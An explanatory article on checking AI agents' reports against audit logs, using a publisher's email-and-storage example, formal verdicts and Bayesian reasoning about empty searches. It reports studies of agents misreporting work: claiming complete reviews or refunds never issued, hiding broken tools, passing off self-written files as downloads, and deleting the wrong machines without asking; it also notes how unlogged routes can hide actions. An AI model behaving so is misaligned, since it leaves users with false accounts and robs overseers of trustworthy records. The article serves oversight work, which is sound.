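# Using audit logs to verify what an AI agent did and did not do

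## What an audit log records and who writes it

An audit log is a file of dated entries, each describing one operation on a computer system. Banks and hospitals kept such logs long before there were AI agents, mainly to reconstruct events after a dispute or a break-in. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a shell (a text interface for running commands), a browser or an email account. At the end of a task, it normally writes a short account of what it did. That account may be wrong, so anyone who depends on it needs another record, such as an audit log, to check it against. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. But *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that the article does not name the records that would show whether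 a particular claim about an agent is true.

Suppose a small publisher gives an agent a mailbox and a storage account containing forty royalty statements. Between nine and ten one morning, the agent works on a request to send three authors their statements. It then reports that it sent three emails and deleted nothing.

The publisher can check the claim about the emails by looking for three sent messages in the mail provider's log and for the messages themselves in the authors' inboxes. The claim that no files were deleted has no matching entry to look up, so the publisher has to search a record that would show a deletion, most likely the storage provider's log, and confirm that it shows none during the hour in question. Alternatively, the publisher can compare the files now in the account with a list from before nine o'clock. How much the log search proves depends on whether the log would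 have recorded a deletion.

The model inside an agent only produces text. To send an email, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, here a recipient, subject, body and attachment. The harness, which is the software that runs the agent, carries out the request and puts the tool's output into the model's next input. In the publisher's case, the harness contacts the mail provider, the provider accepts the message and writes an entry in its own log, and the harness writes another in its file of the run. A single email therefore normally leaves two entries, one written by the provider and one by the harness. The agent's statement that it sent the email is based on the output the harness passed back.

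### The fields of an entry

*Understanding CloudTrail events*, a documentation page from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), contains a sample entry from CloudTrail, AWS's audit log. The table shows it beside an invented entry for the first of the publisher's emails.

| Field | AWS's specimen | The agent's first email |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | User Mary_Major, with the ID of an access key | The royalties account, with the agent's key |
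| Operation | StartLogging | Send message |
| Arguments | Name: myTrail | Recipient, subject, fingerprint of the attachment |
| Target | The CloudTrail service, region us-east-1 | The royalties mailbox |
| Time | 19 July 2023, 21:33:41 UTC | 09:14:07 |
| Result | Response elements: null | Accepted, with a message number |
| Correlation identifier | A request ID | A request ID that the harness also stores |

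The identity in such an entry belongs to a credential. If an agent used Mary Major's key, the identity field would be the same as if she had typed the command herself. Designers of agent systems therefore want several identities in each entry. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for giving agents access to tools, has separate fields for the integration and key that made the call, the user whose identity was used for the read or write, and the person who approved it. Sometimes the system has not yet identified the caller. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a benchmark of the software that runs agents' tool calls, requires the record to show this explicitly and gives no credit for a fixed placeholder string in the identity field.

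A record of an operation is of little use without the operation's arguments. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, proposes a minimum content for audit events. This includes the agent's identifier, the user it acts for, the tool or resource, the action and the decision to allow or refuse it, the time and a correlation identifier. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft under another name, and Zhao and colleagues object that its list still omits the arguments that set an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. The objection seems right, because the entry for the publisher's first email could read "send message, allowed, 09:14" whether the agent sent the statement to the right author or the wrong one.

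To compare timestamps from different logs, a reader needs to know which clock produced each one. According to AWS, a CloudTrail timestamp records when the request was completed, by the clock of the host that served it. An agent's harness uses its own machine's clock. Two accurate entries for the same email can therefore differ by a second or more, and anyone who matches entries by time alone will eventually match the wrong ones.

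The result recorded in a log shows what happened, as distinct from what the agent asked for. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a log design for agents on long tasks, has separate fields for the action the model proposed, the command that actually ran, and the observable outcome, as distinct from the agent's reading of it. Harness logs of the kind described in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) record a tool call and its result as two events with a shared identifier. If the result event is missing, the log doesn't show whether the tool ran. According to AWS, some Amazon services put error codes at the top level of a CloudTrail entry and others put them inside the response elements, so a search that covers only one place will count some refused requests as successes.

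The correlation identifier links entries in different logs to the same action or task. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution whose agents helped check applicants' identities. The logs of the agents' tool calls were good enough for debugging but lacked the case number under which the institution filed its decision, so an auditor who started from a rejected applicant could not reliably find the documents and policy checks behind the rejection. After engineers made the case number mandatory on every tool call, internal auditors could use it to reconstruct the whole chain. However, a case number cannot distinguish two attempts at the same operation within a case. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* therefore gives each attempt its own identifier, so that the entry for an earlier, permitted call cannot pass for the entry for a later one.

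### The possible writers

Two entries with identical fields can differ greatly in value as evidence because trust in a record depends, as Zhao and colleagues put it, on who wrote it and who could change it. The seven possible writers of a record of an agent's actions are listed below, roughly in order of distance from the agent.

The agent itself is the record writer closest to the action. Its closing statement can cover anything, including what it was trying to do, which almost no other record covers. But that statement is also the claim being tested, so it gains no support when the agent repeats it in a tidier form.

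The harness record, which investigators often call a transcript, is by far the best record for reconstructing the course of a run. According to *Agentic process evidence*, the fullest version contains the prompts, the model's reasoning and replies, and every tool call with its arguments and results. It is often the only record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the sole writer of the log in all of them. An agent with access to the machine may be able to edit the file. Even an accurate harness record doesn't show what happens inside a tool call. If the publisher's agent runs a script called "tidy" and the script removes twelve files, the record contains only the command and whatever the script printed, which may be nothing.

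The operating system can keep a process record, a list of the programs that started and the files that changed. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, a process outside the harness's control kept such a list, along with each program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. This record would show the "tidy" script removing files from the local disk, but not the text the script printed. It also would not show files disappearing from the storage account, because those files are on the provider's machines and the local system can record only the network connection.

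A gateway is a component that all traffic of some kind has to pass through. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a firm's mail gateway, which logs the delivery of every external email and computes a hash of each attachment, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. The gateway produces these entries itself, so they do not depend on what the agent or the harness reported. It does not log messages sent by another route, such as a webmail page open in the agent's browser. Its log may also fail to identify the sender if a person and an agent share the account.

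The service on which an action takes effect writes the provider-side audit log. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, want services to record each request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent". The storage provider's log is the natural place to check the claim that the agent deleted nothing, because a deletion has to reach the storage service to take effect, whether it came from a tool call, a script or a browser window. But the log holds only the operations the provider records, and it doesn't cover other services or the agent's own machine. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design cannot handle a service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary.

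The company that serves the model may keep a copy of each call, including the input and output text. Dai and colleagues retrieved the stored copies of all 708 calls from 84 coding runs, and each matched their own outside log byte for byte. The agent's operator cannot change these copies, and they include tool calls that the harness received but did not record. However, they show only what the model requested and what the harness sent back. If the harness reports a failed test to the model as a pass, the copy will contain that false report. The copies also usually lack the output of the last tool call in a run, because the harness doesn't send it back to the model.

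The last records are those kept by the people and organisations that the action affected. The three authors can check their inboxes. Their answers are strong evidence that the emails arrived because they don't depend on the publisher or its suppliers. But they can't reveal a fourth email sent to someone the publisher never thought to ask.

Distance from the agent is only a rough guide to a log's independence. A log is independent if the audited party neither writes it nor can change it, so its independence depends on who is being audited. If the publisher runs its own gateway, the publisher can use the gateway's log to check the agent. An author who suspects the publisher would want the mail provider's log instead.

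The final state of the system is also evidence, though it is not a log. If the storage account holds the same forty statements at ten o'clock as it did at nine, that is better evidence that none is missing than any list of operations. But the comparison requires a trustworthy list from nine o'clock, and it cannot rule out that the agent deleted a file and then restored it. The mailbox's sent folder is even weaker evidence, because an agent that can send from the mailbox can often delete from it too. A final state is also a poor guide to the sequence of events. When Dai and colleagues gave AI models only the final code from a programming run, the models identified the fault the agent had worked on in at most 17% of runs. With the harness record, they identified it in 74% to 91%.

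### Occurrence, completeness and integrity

Financial auditors have long distinguished two ways a company's books can be wrong. *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)*, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers how an auditor finds where a company's accounts may be materially misstated. Accounts contain assertions, which the IAASB's draft text of September 2019 defines as "representations, explicit or otherwise". A company that lists its sales for the year asserts that none were invented (occurrence) and that the list omits no sale that belongs on it (completeness). To test occurrence, the auditor starts from an entry and looks for the event behind it, while to test completeness, the auditor starts from outside sources, such as confirmations from customers, and looks for the matching entry in the books.

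Zhao and colleagues apply the distinction to records of agents. A log has occurrence if the actions it records happened, and completeness if it records every action of the relevant kind. Completeness is relative to a kind of action and a period, so a mail log may record every message sent in March but none of the messages that were only opened.

A log has integrity if its entries have not changed since they were written. This is easy to mistake for completeness, which is a separate property. In an example constructed by Zhao and colleagues, an agent's log carries a valid signature, and each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so that later edits to single entries would show. The log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four. This can happen without anyone altering an entry, because the fourth email may never have been logged.

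The publisher's agent has made two claims that need different kinds of evidence. The claim that it sent the three emails is about occurrence, and three entries for messages that really left will establish it. If "three" also means "no more than three", the publisher needs completeness as well, in a mail log that would have recorded a fourth message sent between nine and ten. The claim that the agent deleted nothing depends on completeness from the start, because a storage log that supports it contains no deletion entry to check. Both claims depend on the integrity of the logs, but tampering can more easily support a false claim about deletions. Someone could hide a deletion by removing its entry from the storage log, whereas making a false claim about the emails look true would require forging a convincing entry in the mail log.

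## Confirming that an agent performed an action

To confirm that the publisher's agent sent its three emails, someone has to compare each entry in the mail provider's log with what the publisher asked for. This check is necessary because studies from 2025 and 2026 found that agents' reports are often unreliable.

### How often agents misreport their work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked the claims in 435 work reports, each from a different real session between a developer and a coding agent, against the record of the session up to that point. They found that 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the share of reports containing a false claim is probably lower.

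The same researchers classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Only 13 misstated whether or when an action had occurred, or what it had changed, while 235 overstated what the work had achieved, often when the agent had made real edits and the tests passed. Users probably find it easier to notice that a feature still fails than that a command never ran, so this collection may undercount invented actions. Even so, checking only whether the agent acted would miss most of these errors.

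*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether agents had done what they claimed. The researchers gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and ran each task twenty times per model (one model refused three of the tasks). They counted a file as read if a tool had given the agent even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Agents claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. The researchers used large collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates do not carry over to a job as short as sending three emails.

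Anthropic describes honesty in agentic settings as "markedly improved" in Claude Opus 4.8. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, the later Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading responses of the twelve models, but it still gave them in 59% of its incomplete runs.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) is a closer parallel to the publisher's problem because it compares agents' claims with the state of a database. It examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight families of models. Agents failed the task in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those (36% of the failures, but only 6% of all runs) the agent still claimed success in its closing message, for instance by reporting a refund it had never issued. Advani also had other language models read the runs and identify the false claims of success. The best of them scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is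 perfect, so having a second model read the transcript is a poor substitute for checking the database.

Agents also conceal obstacles. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models tasks with deliberate faults, such as a broken file-reading tool. With that tool broken, the share of answers that failed to mention the problem ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. Some agents that could not download a document wrote one themselves and presented it as the download. In *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents, agents deceived more often in all three types of task when the instructions gave them a reason to report success.

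Agents also sometimes report that a task is unfinished when they have completed it. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents label each message to a simulated customer with the stage the task had reached, then determined the true stage by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment. Leaving formatting errors aside, GPT-6 Astra named the right stage every time while work was under way. Once the task was complete, only 48% of its labels were right, and the wrong ones all named an earlier stage. A publisher who trusted such a report might have the agent send the same emails twice.

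### Matching the claim to an entry

The check begins with a claim specific enough to match against a log entry. "The agent sent three emails" leaves out the recipients, the attachments and the time. A checkable claim about one email would be that the agent sent it from the royalties mailbox to a named author between nine and ten, with the statement that has a particular hash attached. The publisher should take the recipient from its own request and compute the hash from its own copy of the statement. If it took both from the harness record, a statement sent to the wrong author would pass the check, because the harness record and the mail provider's log would show the same wrong address.

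Next, the publisher looks for the entry in the provider's log. If the harness also stored the request ID, the publisher can use it to find the entry directly. Otherwise, the publisher has to search the entries from that hour by recipient and hash, and should keep every match, since a retry can create two entries. Each entry can confirm only one of the three emails. If the search finds nothing, the claim is unconfirmed, but that doesn't prove the agent sent nothing.

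The publisher then compares the entry with the claim field by field, starting with the identity and the target, because agents sometimes do real work in the wrong place. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded to the project's main repository, but the request was for a contributor's separate copy. Anyone who searched the log only for a successful upload by that agent would have confirmed the report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a more destructive example from a simulated deployment. A user had authorised the model to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. When the model could not find them, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed active processes and removed working copies of code. The machine names in a log would have been the best clue to the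 mistake.

A content hash shows whether the agent acted on the right version of a file. For program code, a commit identifier, which marks a saved version of the code, can be used the same way. Another agent in Yang and colleagues' collection uploaded a fix and reported the live system "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but its result contained the identifier of an older commit, and the new version had not yet started.

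Timestamps can disprove a claim. A third agent reported that its fix was "already on that PR" (a pull request, or proposal to merge changes into a project), but that pull request had been merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix.

The next thing to check after the fields is the result code, which has to come from the provider's own entry because the harness record contains only the code the harness received. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) shows how the two codes can differ. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an online order, received a forged success code from the network layer and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Four of the six text-based agents in the study declared completion in at least 99% of the runs with such interventions, though between 54% and 85% of those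 runs had failed.

The last step is to inspect the resulting state by a route the agent does not control. Here the publisher can ask each author to open the message and its attachment. The inspection should cover a file's contents, because the invented downloads that Guo and colleagues observed would pass a test for a file of the right name. Comparing them with the genuine document, where one exists, would expose them. The inspection should follow soon after the action, before other people's changes hide the effect or produce one that looks the same.

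### Requested, accepted, effective and attributable

These steps can establish four different things about an action, and people easily mistake one for another. The table lists the four for one of the publisher's emails.

| Finding | Evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The request was made | A tool call in the harness record and a matching entry at the provider | Whether the provider refused it |
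| The provider accepted it | A success code and a message number in the provider's entry | Whether the message reached the author |
| It took effect | The right statement in the author's inbox | Who sent it |
| This agent made it | A credential that only this agent holds, or a request ID that also appears in the harness record | Whether anyone approved it |

The finding that people most often overinterpret is that a service accepted a request. A mail provider can accept a message that the recipient's server later returns, and a shop can accept a refund request that its staff then decline. In both cases the log correctly records a success, but only for the acceptance, not for the delivery or the refund.

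An action can also take effect without the agent receiving confirmation. If the connection drops after the provider has sent the email but before its reply arrives, the harness will record a failure. The agent may then report in good faith that it could not send the email, even though the author received it. The provider's log entry and the author's inbox will show whether the email was sent, so the publisher should check both before allowing another attempt.

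### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues describe a case where the evidence for these findings varies from one email to the next. They invented the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case doesn't show how often any of this happens. In it, a firm uses an agent to summarise documents and email them, and says that "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues narrow this to the claim that, in March 2026, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm fell within a grant that a signed-in person had approved beforehand. A grant is a recorded permission, which here names the recipient and the hash of the attachment.

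The relevant records are the agent's own log, the authorization server's record of grants, and the firm's mail gateway's record of deliveries. One email that demonstrably broke the rule contradicts the claim that every email complied. Supporting that claim requires evidence that the records captured every email the rule covers and that each one complied. If the evidence falls short of both standards, the claim can't be decided.

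In the first state, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows the agent to send email to any domain and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do but does not record what it sent, so the auditor cannot tell whether the claim about March is true.

In the second state, three logs have matching records of an email labelled tx-19. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user, Alvarez, had approved a grant for a particular recipient and attachment. The agent's log cites that grant. The gateway recorded a delivery to the same recipient at 10:02:15, with a matching hash that it had computed itself. The auditor can conclude that this email was approved and left the firm. To confirm the claim about the whole month, the auditor still has to find a match for every other delivery.

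The third email, tx-23, went to a press address. The agent's log and the gateway's both record it, so there is no doubt that the agent sent it. The agent's log also contains a confirmation under Alvarez's account, made in the agent's own chat interface, but the authorization server has no grant for the email. The confirmation doesn't establish approval, because the audited party wrote the only record of it. If the server's log is complete for the period, the approval the policy requires did not exist, and tx-23 contradicts the firm's claim, though Alvarez may still have wanted to send the email.

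The agent's log contains neither a grant nor a correlation identifier for tx-31, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. No surviving record contains a grant for this email or for tx-23, but a grant for tx-31 may have been in the lost log. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat tx-31 differently from tx-23, calling it undecidable and reporting the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

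In the last state, the agent's signed log lacks a fourth email that the gateway recorded. The email certainly left the firm, but the agent may have sent it by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the shared account. The authorization server has no matching grant, but the policy covers only emails from the agent, so this one too is undecidable until a further record identifies the sender. The case thus ends with a clear contradiction from tx-23 and two emails that the available records cannot resolve. (The same paper proves, under stated assumptions, that the audited party's own records can never be enough to support such a claim.)

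### Attributing the action to one agent

The fourth email shows that a log can establish an action and its effect without identifying the actor. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gateway record which client program sent each message, which would separate the agent from a person typing in a mail application. Giving the agent its own credential is even simpler. If neither exists, a tool call in the harness record with the same recipient, hash and request ID is good evidence that the agent sent the message. The lack of such a call does not rule out the agent, since a script it ran could have sent the message.

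*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two sources of the problem besides shared accounts: some agents serve several people without recording whose task each action belonged to, and some organisations' identity systems do not link an agent to anyone responsible for it. It recommends giving each agent a persistent identifier tied to a named owner, and banning agents from borrowing users' credentials. If an agent has several users, the log must also record who requested each task.

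An audit log can attribute an action to the wrong person even when the credential used was valid. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies agents that draw on a shared store of logins belonging to 99 simulated users. An agent working for one user may retrieve another user's login and act through that account. The provider's log entry would then show the account holder, who did not request the action. To detect this, an investigator has to compare the account holder with a separate record of who made the request.

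Delegation creates a similar ambiguity even when everyone uses the right account, because an agent with a user's key looks like the user in the log. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a credential with separate identifiers for the user and the agent, which the service copies into its log. JSON Web Tokens, a common format for such credentials, already have an "act" (actor) field for the agent's identifier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents should be unable to transfer their credentials. Otherwise, an entry with an agent's identifier might record the actions of another program that the agent gave its key to.

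When several agents share a task, the log may correctly identify the last agent but not show who requested the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a request that passes from an orchestrator, an agent that hands out work, through two other agents to the tool that writes the data. Each agent has a valid identity, but no record links the write to the person who asked for it. The paper cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. *Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes measuring the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the entire chain.

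To recover the chain, an investigator needs identifiers that connect its steps. A sample log entry in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has one identifier for the whole workflow, one for the current step and one for the step that called it, as well as the identities of both agents. If one agent asks another to delete a file, an investigator can use these to trace the deletion back to the request. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, requires the orchestrator's log to include these details for each agent it directs, and a summary of the agent's output does not meet this requirement. Summaries are also weak evidence because, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

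When two copies of the same agent run at once, the log needs a separate identifier for each run. In the records that Zhao and colleagues constructed, the agent appears as "doc-agent/2.4.1", the software's name and version, so an investigator could not tell two copies apart by that name. The service should derive the run identifier from the credential rather than copy a name supplied by the caller, because a supplied name would be only the agent's own claim about its identity.

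## Why a missing entry proves less than a recorded one

An authentic entry in the mail provider's log can confirm that the publisher's agent sent an email, but no single entry can confirm that the agent deleted nothing between nine and ten, because one unrecorded deletion would make that claim false. Zhao and colleagues built a small formal model of this difference and proved what an auditor can conclude within it.

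### The model and its verdicts

In the model, the audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out actions, but it never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records.

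Each claim in the model is that every action of a certain kind met a stated policy. The publisher's claim has this form because it means that every operation the agent performed on the storage account between nine and ten was something other than a deletion. As in the email case, the verdict is "contradicted" if one authenticated action broke the policy, "supported" if the records demonstrably captured every relevant action and each complied, and "undecidable" otherwise. If the verdict is "undecidable", the auditor must name the missing record.

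*Auditable Agents*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, introduced the undecidable verdict and applied it to single actions. For example, if a policy requires a user's approval before a tool call but the log has no field for approvals, the log cannot show whether any call complied. When a claim covers many actions, the log may be missing whole entries as well as fields.

Zhao and colleagues also require the auditor's decision rule to be sound, meaning it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. This is stricter than ordinary auditing, which allows a small risk of error.

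### Two histories with the same record

Suppose the harness record for the hour lists only three emails. The agent may have done nothing else, or it may also have run an unrecorded script that deleted a royalty statement. The harness record is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only that record has to give the same verdict in both on the claim that the agent did nothing else. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent ran the script, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did nothing else, so the verdict has to be "undecidable". This result is the model's central lemma, and the argument above is its full proof.

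Disproving the claim takes much less than confirming it. Suppose the storage provider's log contains an authentic entry for a deletion made at 09:40 with a key that only the agent holds. Independent writers are accurate in the model, so the deletion took place in every history that fits the records. The claim is therefore false, even if the log missed other events.

Zhao and colleagues prove this proposition for a slightly harder case, in which the policy allows an action if a person has approved it. The auditor then needs evidence that the action happened and a complete log of approvals with none for that action. An incomplete log is not enough, as with the email whose server log was lost. A contradiction can therefore depend on finding that something did not happen.

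The corollary on coverage is that no sound rule can ever support the claim if a violating action could be added to every history without changing the independent records the auditor reads. If such an action is added to a history in which the claim is true, and the audited party leaves it out of its own records, the auditor sees the same records whether the claim is true or false, so the lemma rules out "supported". The publisher therefore needs a record that a deletion would have changed, such as the storage provider's log, because reading the harness record more carefully can't solve this. The same argument applies to approvals. If only the audited party recorded an approval, the records also fit a history in which nobody gave it.

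The corollary on integrity extends this to signed and hash-chained logs like the one that lacked the fourth email. Even if the team gives an outsider a checkpoint, which is a fingerprint of the log at a given moment, an action that never became an entry changes nothing the auditor can verify. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) relies on this result and describes a similar limit for records of individual decisions, such as a platform's reasons for restricting a post. A record with false contents passes all four of the paper's mechanical checks, because checking whether a record is true requires information from outside it.

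The least realistic assumption in the model is that the audited party never invents an action, since agents have reported refunds they never issued. Both corollaries would still hold without that assumption, because dropping it only adds histories that fit the same records. But the proposition would then need the provider's entry for the action, because an entry in the agent's own log would no longer prove that the action happened. Zhao and colleagues also stress that their corollaries state only necessary conditions. Even an independent record can't support the claim if some actions can bypass it.

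The coverage problem also limits *Notarized Agents* (2026), a design in which the services that an agent calls issue receipts for its actions. An agent that calls no such service produces no receipts, and its owner "cannot distinguish 'agent did nothing' from 'agent did things off-network'". *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording several agents at once, reduces the problem by numbering the entries on each monitored channel, such as tool calls. If entry 41 follows entry 39, the reader knows that entry 40 is missing. But an action taken through an unmonitored channel gets no number, so it leaves no gap.

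### How much an empty search is worth

The model asks whether a log is complete, but many real logs record most actions of a kind and miss some. The value of an empty search in such a log depends on two numbers. The prior probability, p, is the chance that the agent deleted something, as judged before the search. The capture probability, c, is the chance that a deletion, had it occurred, would have left an entry in the log searched. If the log contains no false entries, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a deletion occurred even though the search found nothing:

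p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the chance of a deletion that left no entry. The denominator adds the chance that there was no deletion, so it is the total chance that the search finds no entry.

Imagine 1,000 mornings like the publisher's, with p = 0.1, so the agent deletes something on 100 of them. If c = 0.95, then 95 of those deletions leave an entry and 5 do not. The search finds nothing on 905 mornings, and the agent deleted something on 5 of these, or about 0.6%. If the log records only half of all deletions, the search finds nothing on 950 mornings, and the agent deleted something on 50 of these, or about 5.3%. If the provider doesn't log deletions at all, the search never finds anything and the probability of a deletion stays at 10%. The table adds two other priors.

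| Prior probability of a deletion | After an empty search, c = 0.95 | c = 0.5 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 33% | 50% |

If someone had told the agent to tidy the storage account, a prior of 50% that it deleted a file might be suitable. Finding no entry in even a good log would still leave a probability of nearly 5%. Two investigators who search the same log and find nothing can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the agent deleted the file, if they started with different priors.

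The formula also clarifies the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. An empty search multiplies the odds of a deletion by 1 − c, so it lowers them whenever c is above zero. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit*, a LessWrong post, therefore argues that the saying is never exactly true but describes a limit. As the chance of a trace approaches zero, the multiplier approaches one, and an empty search changes the odds less and less.

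If the log contains no false entries, finding one entry raises the probability of a deletion to 100%, even if the log records only half of all deletions. If a false entry appeared on one in every thousand mornings without a deletion, finding an entry would still raise the probability to about 98%, with p = 0.1 and c = 0.5. An entry in an incomplete log can therefore be excellent evidence that something happened, even though a missing entry is poor evidence that it did not.

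c has to be estimated for the kind of action in question. A log that records 95% of deletions may record none of those made through one kind of request, and an agent trying to hide a deletion might choose that kind. Using the average over past deletions would then greatly overstate how strongly an empty search suggests that the agent deleted nothing.

Under a sound rule, the publisher's claim is undecidable even at 0.6%, because the records are consistent with a deletion that was never logged. The publisher could still sensibly act on that figure if it can restore a lost statement from a backup. A hospital might want far stronger evidence before telling patients that an agent never copied their files to an outside address. The acceptable amount of doubt depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion would cause, and it is best to set that amount before the search.

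### Adding a second log

A second log reduces the doubt only to the extent that it fails independently of the first. Suppose the storage provider's log records 80% of deletions, and so does a backup service's list of changed files. If the prior probability of a deletion is 10%, finding no entry in the provider's log lowers it to 2.2%. If the two services fail independently, both will miss a deletion only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Finding no entry in the backup service's list as well then lowers the probability to about 0.4%.

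Now suppose both services get their information from the same stream of events, so any deletion missing from one is missing from the other. The second search then adds nothing, and the probability stays at 2.2%. Cases in between are probably common. For example, if the backup list records half of the deletions that the provider's log missed, the probability falls to 1.1%.

The backup list's value as evidence therefore depends on its chance of recording a deletion that the provider's log missed, which can be far below its overall chance of recording a deletion. For the same reason, a dashboard built from the harness record adds nothing to an empty search of that record, because anything missing from the record is also missing from the dashboard.

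### Samples that contain no cases

Sometimes there are too many runs to check them all. Suppose the publisher's agent has completed 1,000 runs, and an editor thoroughly checks 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no deletions. The rule of three gives an upper limit on how often the agent deletes files. If an event occurs in none of n cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, for n above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had caused no deaths or complications.

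The rule comes from the chance of seeing no cases in n independent runs, which is (1 − q)ⁿ if the true rate is q. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For the editor's 300 runs, the limit is 3/300, or 1%.

At a rate of 1%, ten of the 1,000 runs would contain a deletion. The sample is even weaker evidence against a single deletion, because if only one run contained one, a random sample of 300 would miss that run 70% of the time. The editor can therefore say that deletions are rare, but can't say there were none unless someone checks the other 700 runs.

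The rule also assumes that the editor would have noticed any deletion in a sampled run. If the editor relied on a log that records only half of all deletions, the limit would double to 2%. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) also warns against treating three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in a future sample. The rule limits the underlying rate, but the count in any one sample also varies by chance.

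The publisher can use the same rule to test a log's capture probability. If it makes 60 test deletions and finds an entry for every one, it can be 95% confident that the log misses no more than about 5% of deletions of that type. Ten successful tests would still be compatible with a log that misses a quarter of such deletions. Neither result applies to deletions made in a way the publisher did not test.

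### What "no evidence" can mean

After an empty search, the publisher might write "we found no evidence of a deletion", "the evidence shows there was no deletion" or "we could not tell whether there was a deletion". These statements make different claims, but readers easily confuse them.

"We found no evidence" describes only the search, so it can be true even if someone searched the wrong log. Scott Alexander's essay *The phrase no evidence is a red flag* asks whether there is "no evidence" that King Henry VIII had a spleen. Probably nobody ever examined him for one, but he obviously had one. In the formula, c is zero, so the lack of evidence doesn't change the very high prior. An agent's operator who reports "no evidence" of a deletion should also say which logs were searched and whether those logs would have shown a deletion.

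To claim that "the evidence shows that there was no deletion", the publisher has to take two further steps. The first is to show that the log has no entry for a deletion, which takes more than failing to find one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, distinguish a record missing from the results of one search from a record missing from everything available to the person checking. To show that a record is missing from everything available, that person has to know that the search covered every relevant source, the whole period and every form the record could take.

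*Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) turns this requirement into a procedure for checking whether agents in a group met their obligations. A verifier reviews the log page by page, and a negative result on one page counts only for that page. To certify that an obligation went unmet, the verifier must have checked every page and event, found no sign of fulfilment, and confirmed that there was a deadline. It cannot certify this if the result for any page is uncertain.

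Even a perfect search of this kind shows only what the log contains. The publisher still has to show that a deletion would have left an entry in it. Wu and colleagues construct a case in which an event has happened but its record is missing. An agent asks an identity service to disable an account, and the service has to supply a record of the final result by time 30. Someone who checks at time 31 correctly reports that the record is missing. But the service had observed the account as disabled at time 24, and its record arrived late, at time 40, so anyone who inferred at time 31 that the account was still active would have been wrong.

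"We could not tell" is the right statement when the records fit both a deletion and no deletion. It is useful if it names the record that would have settled the question, because the publisher can then start keeping that record. Softening it to "we found no evidence" would be a mistake, because many readers would take that as reassurance.

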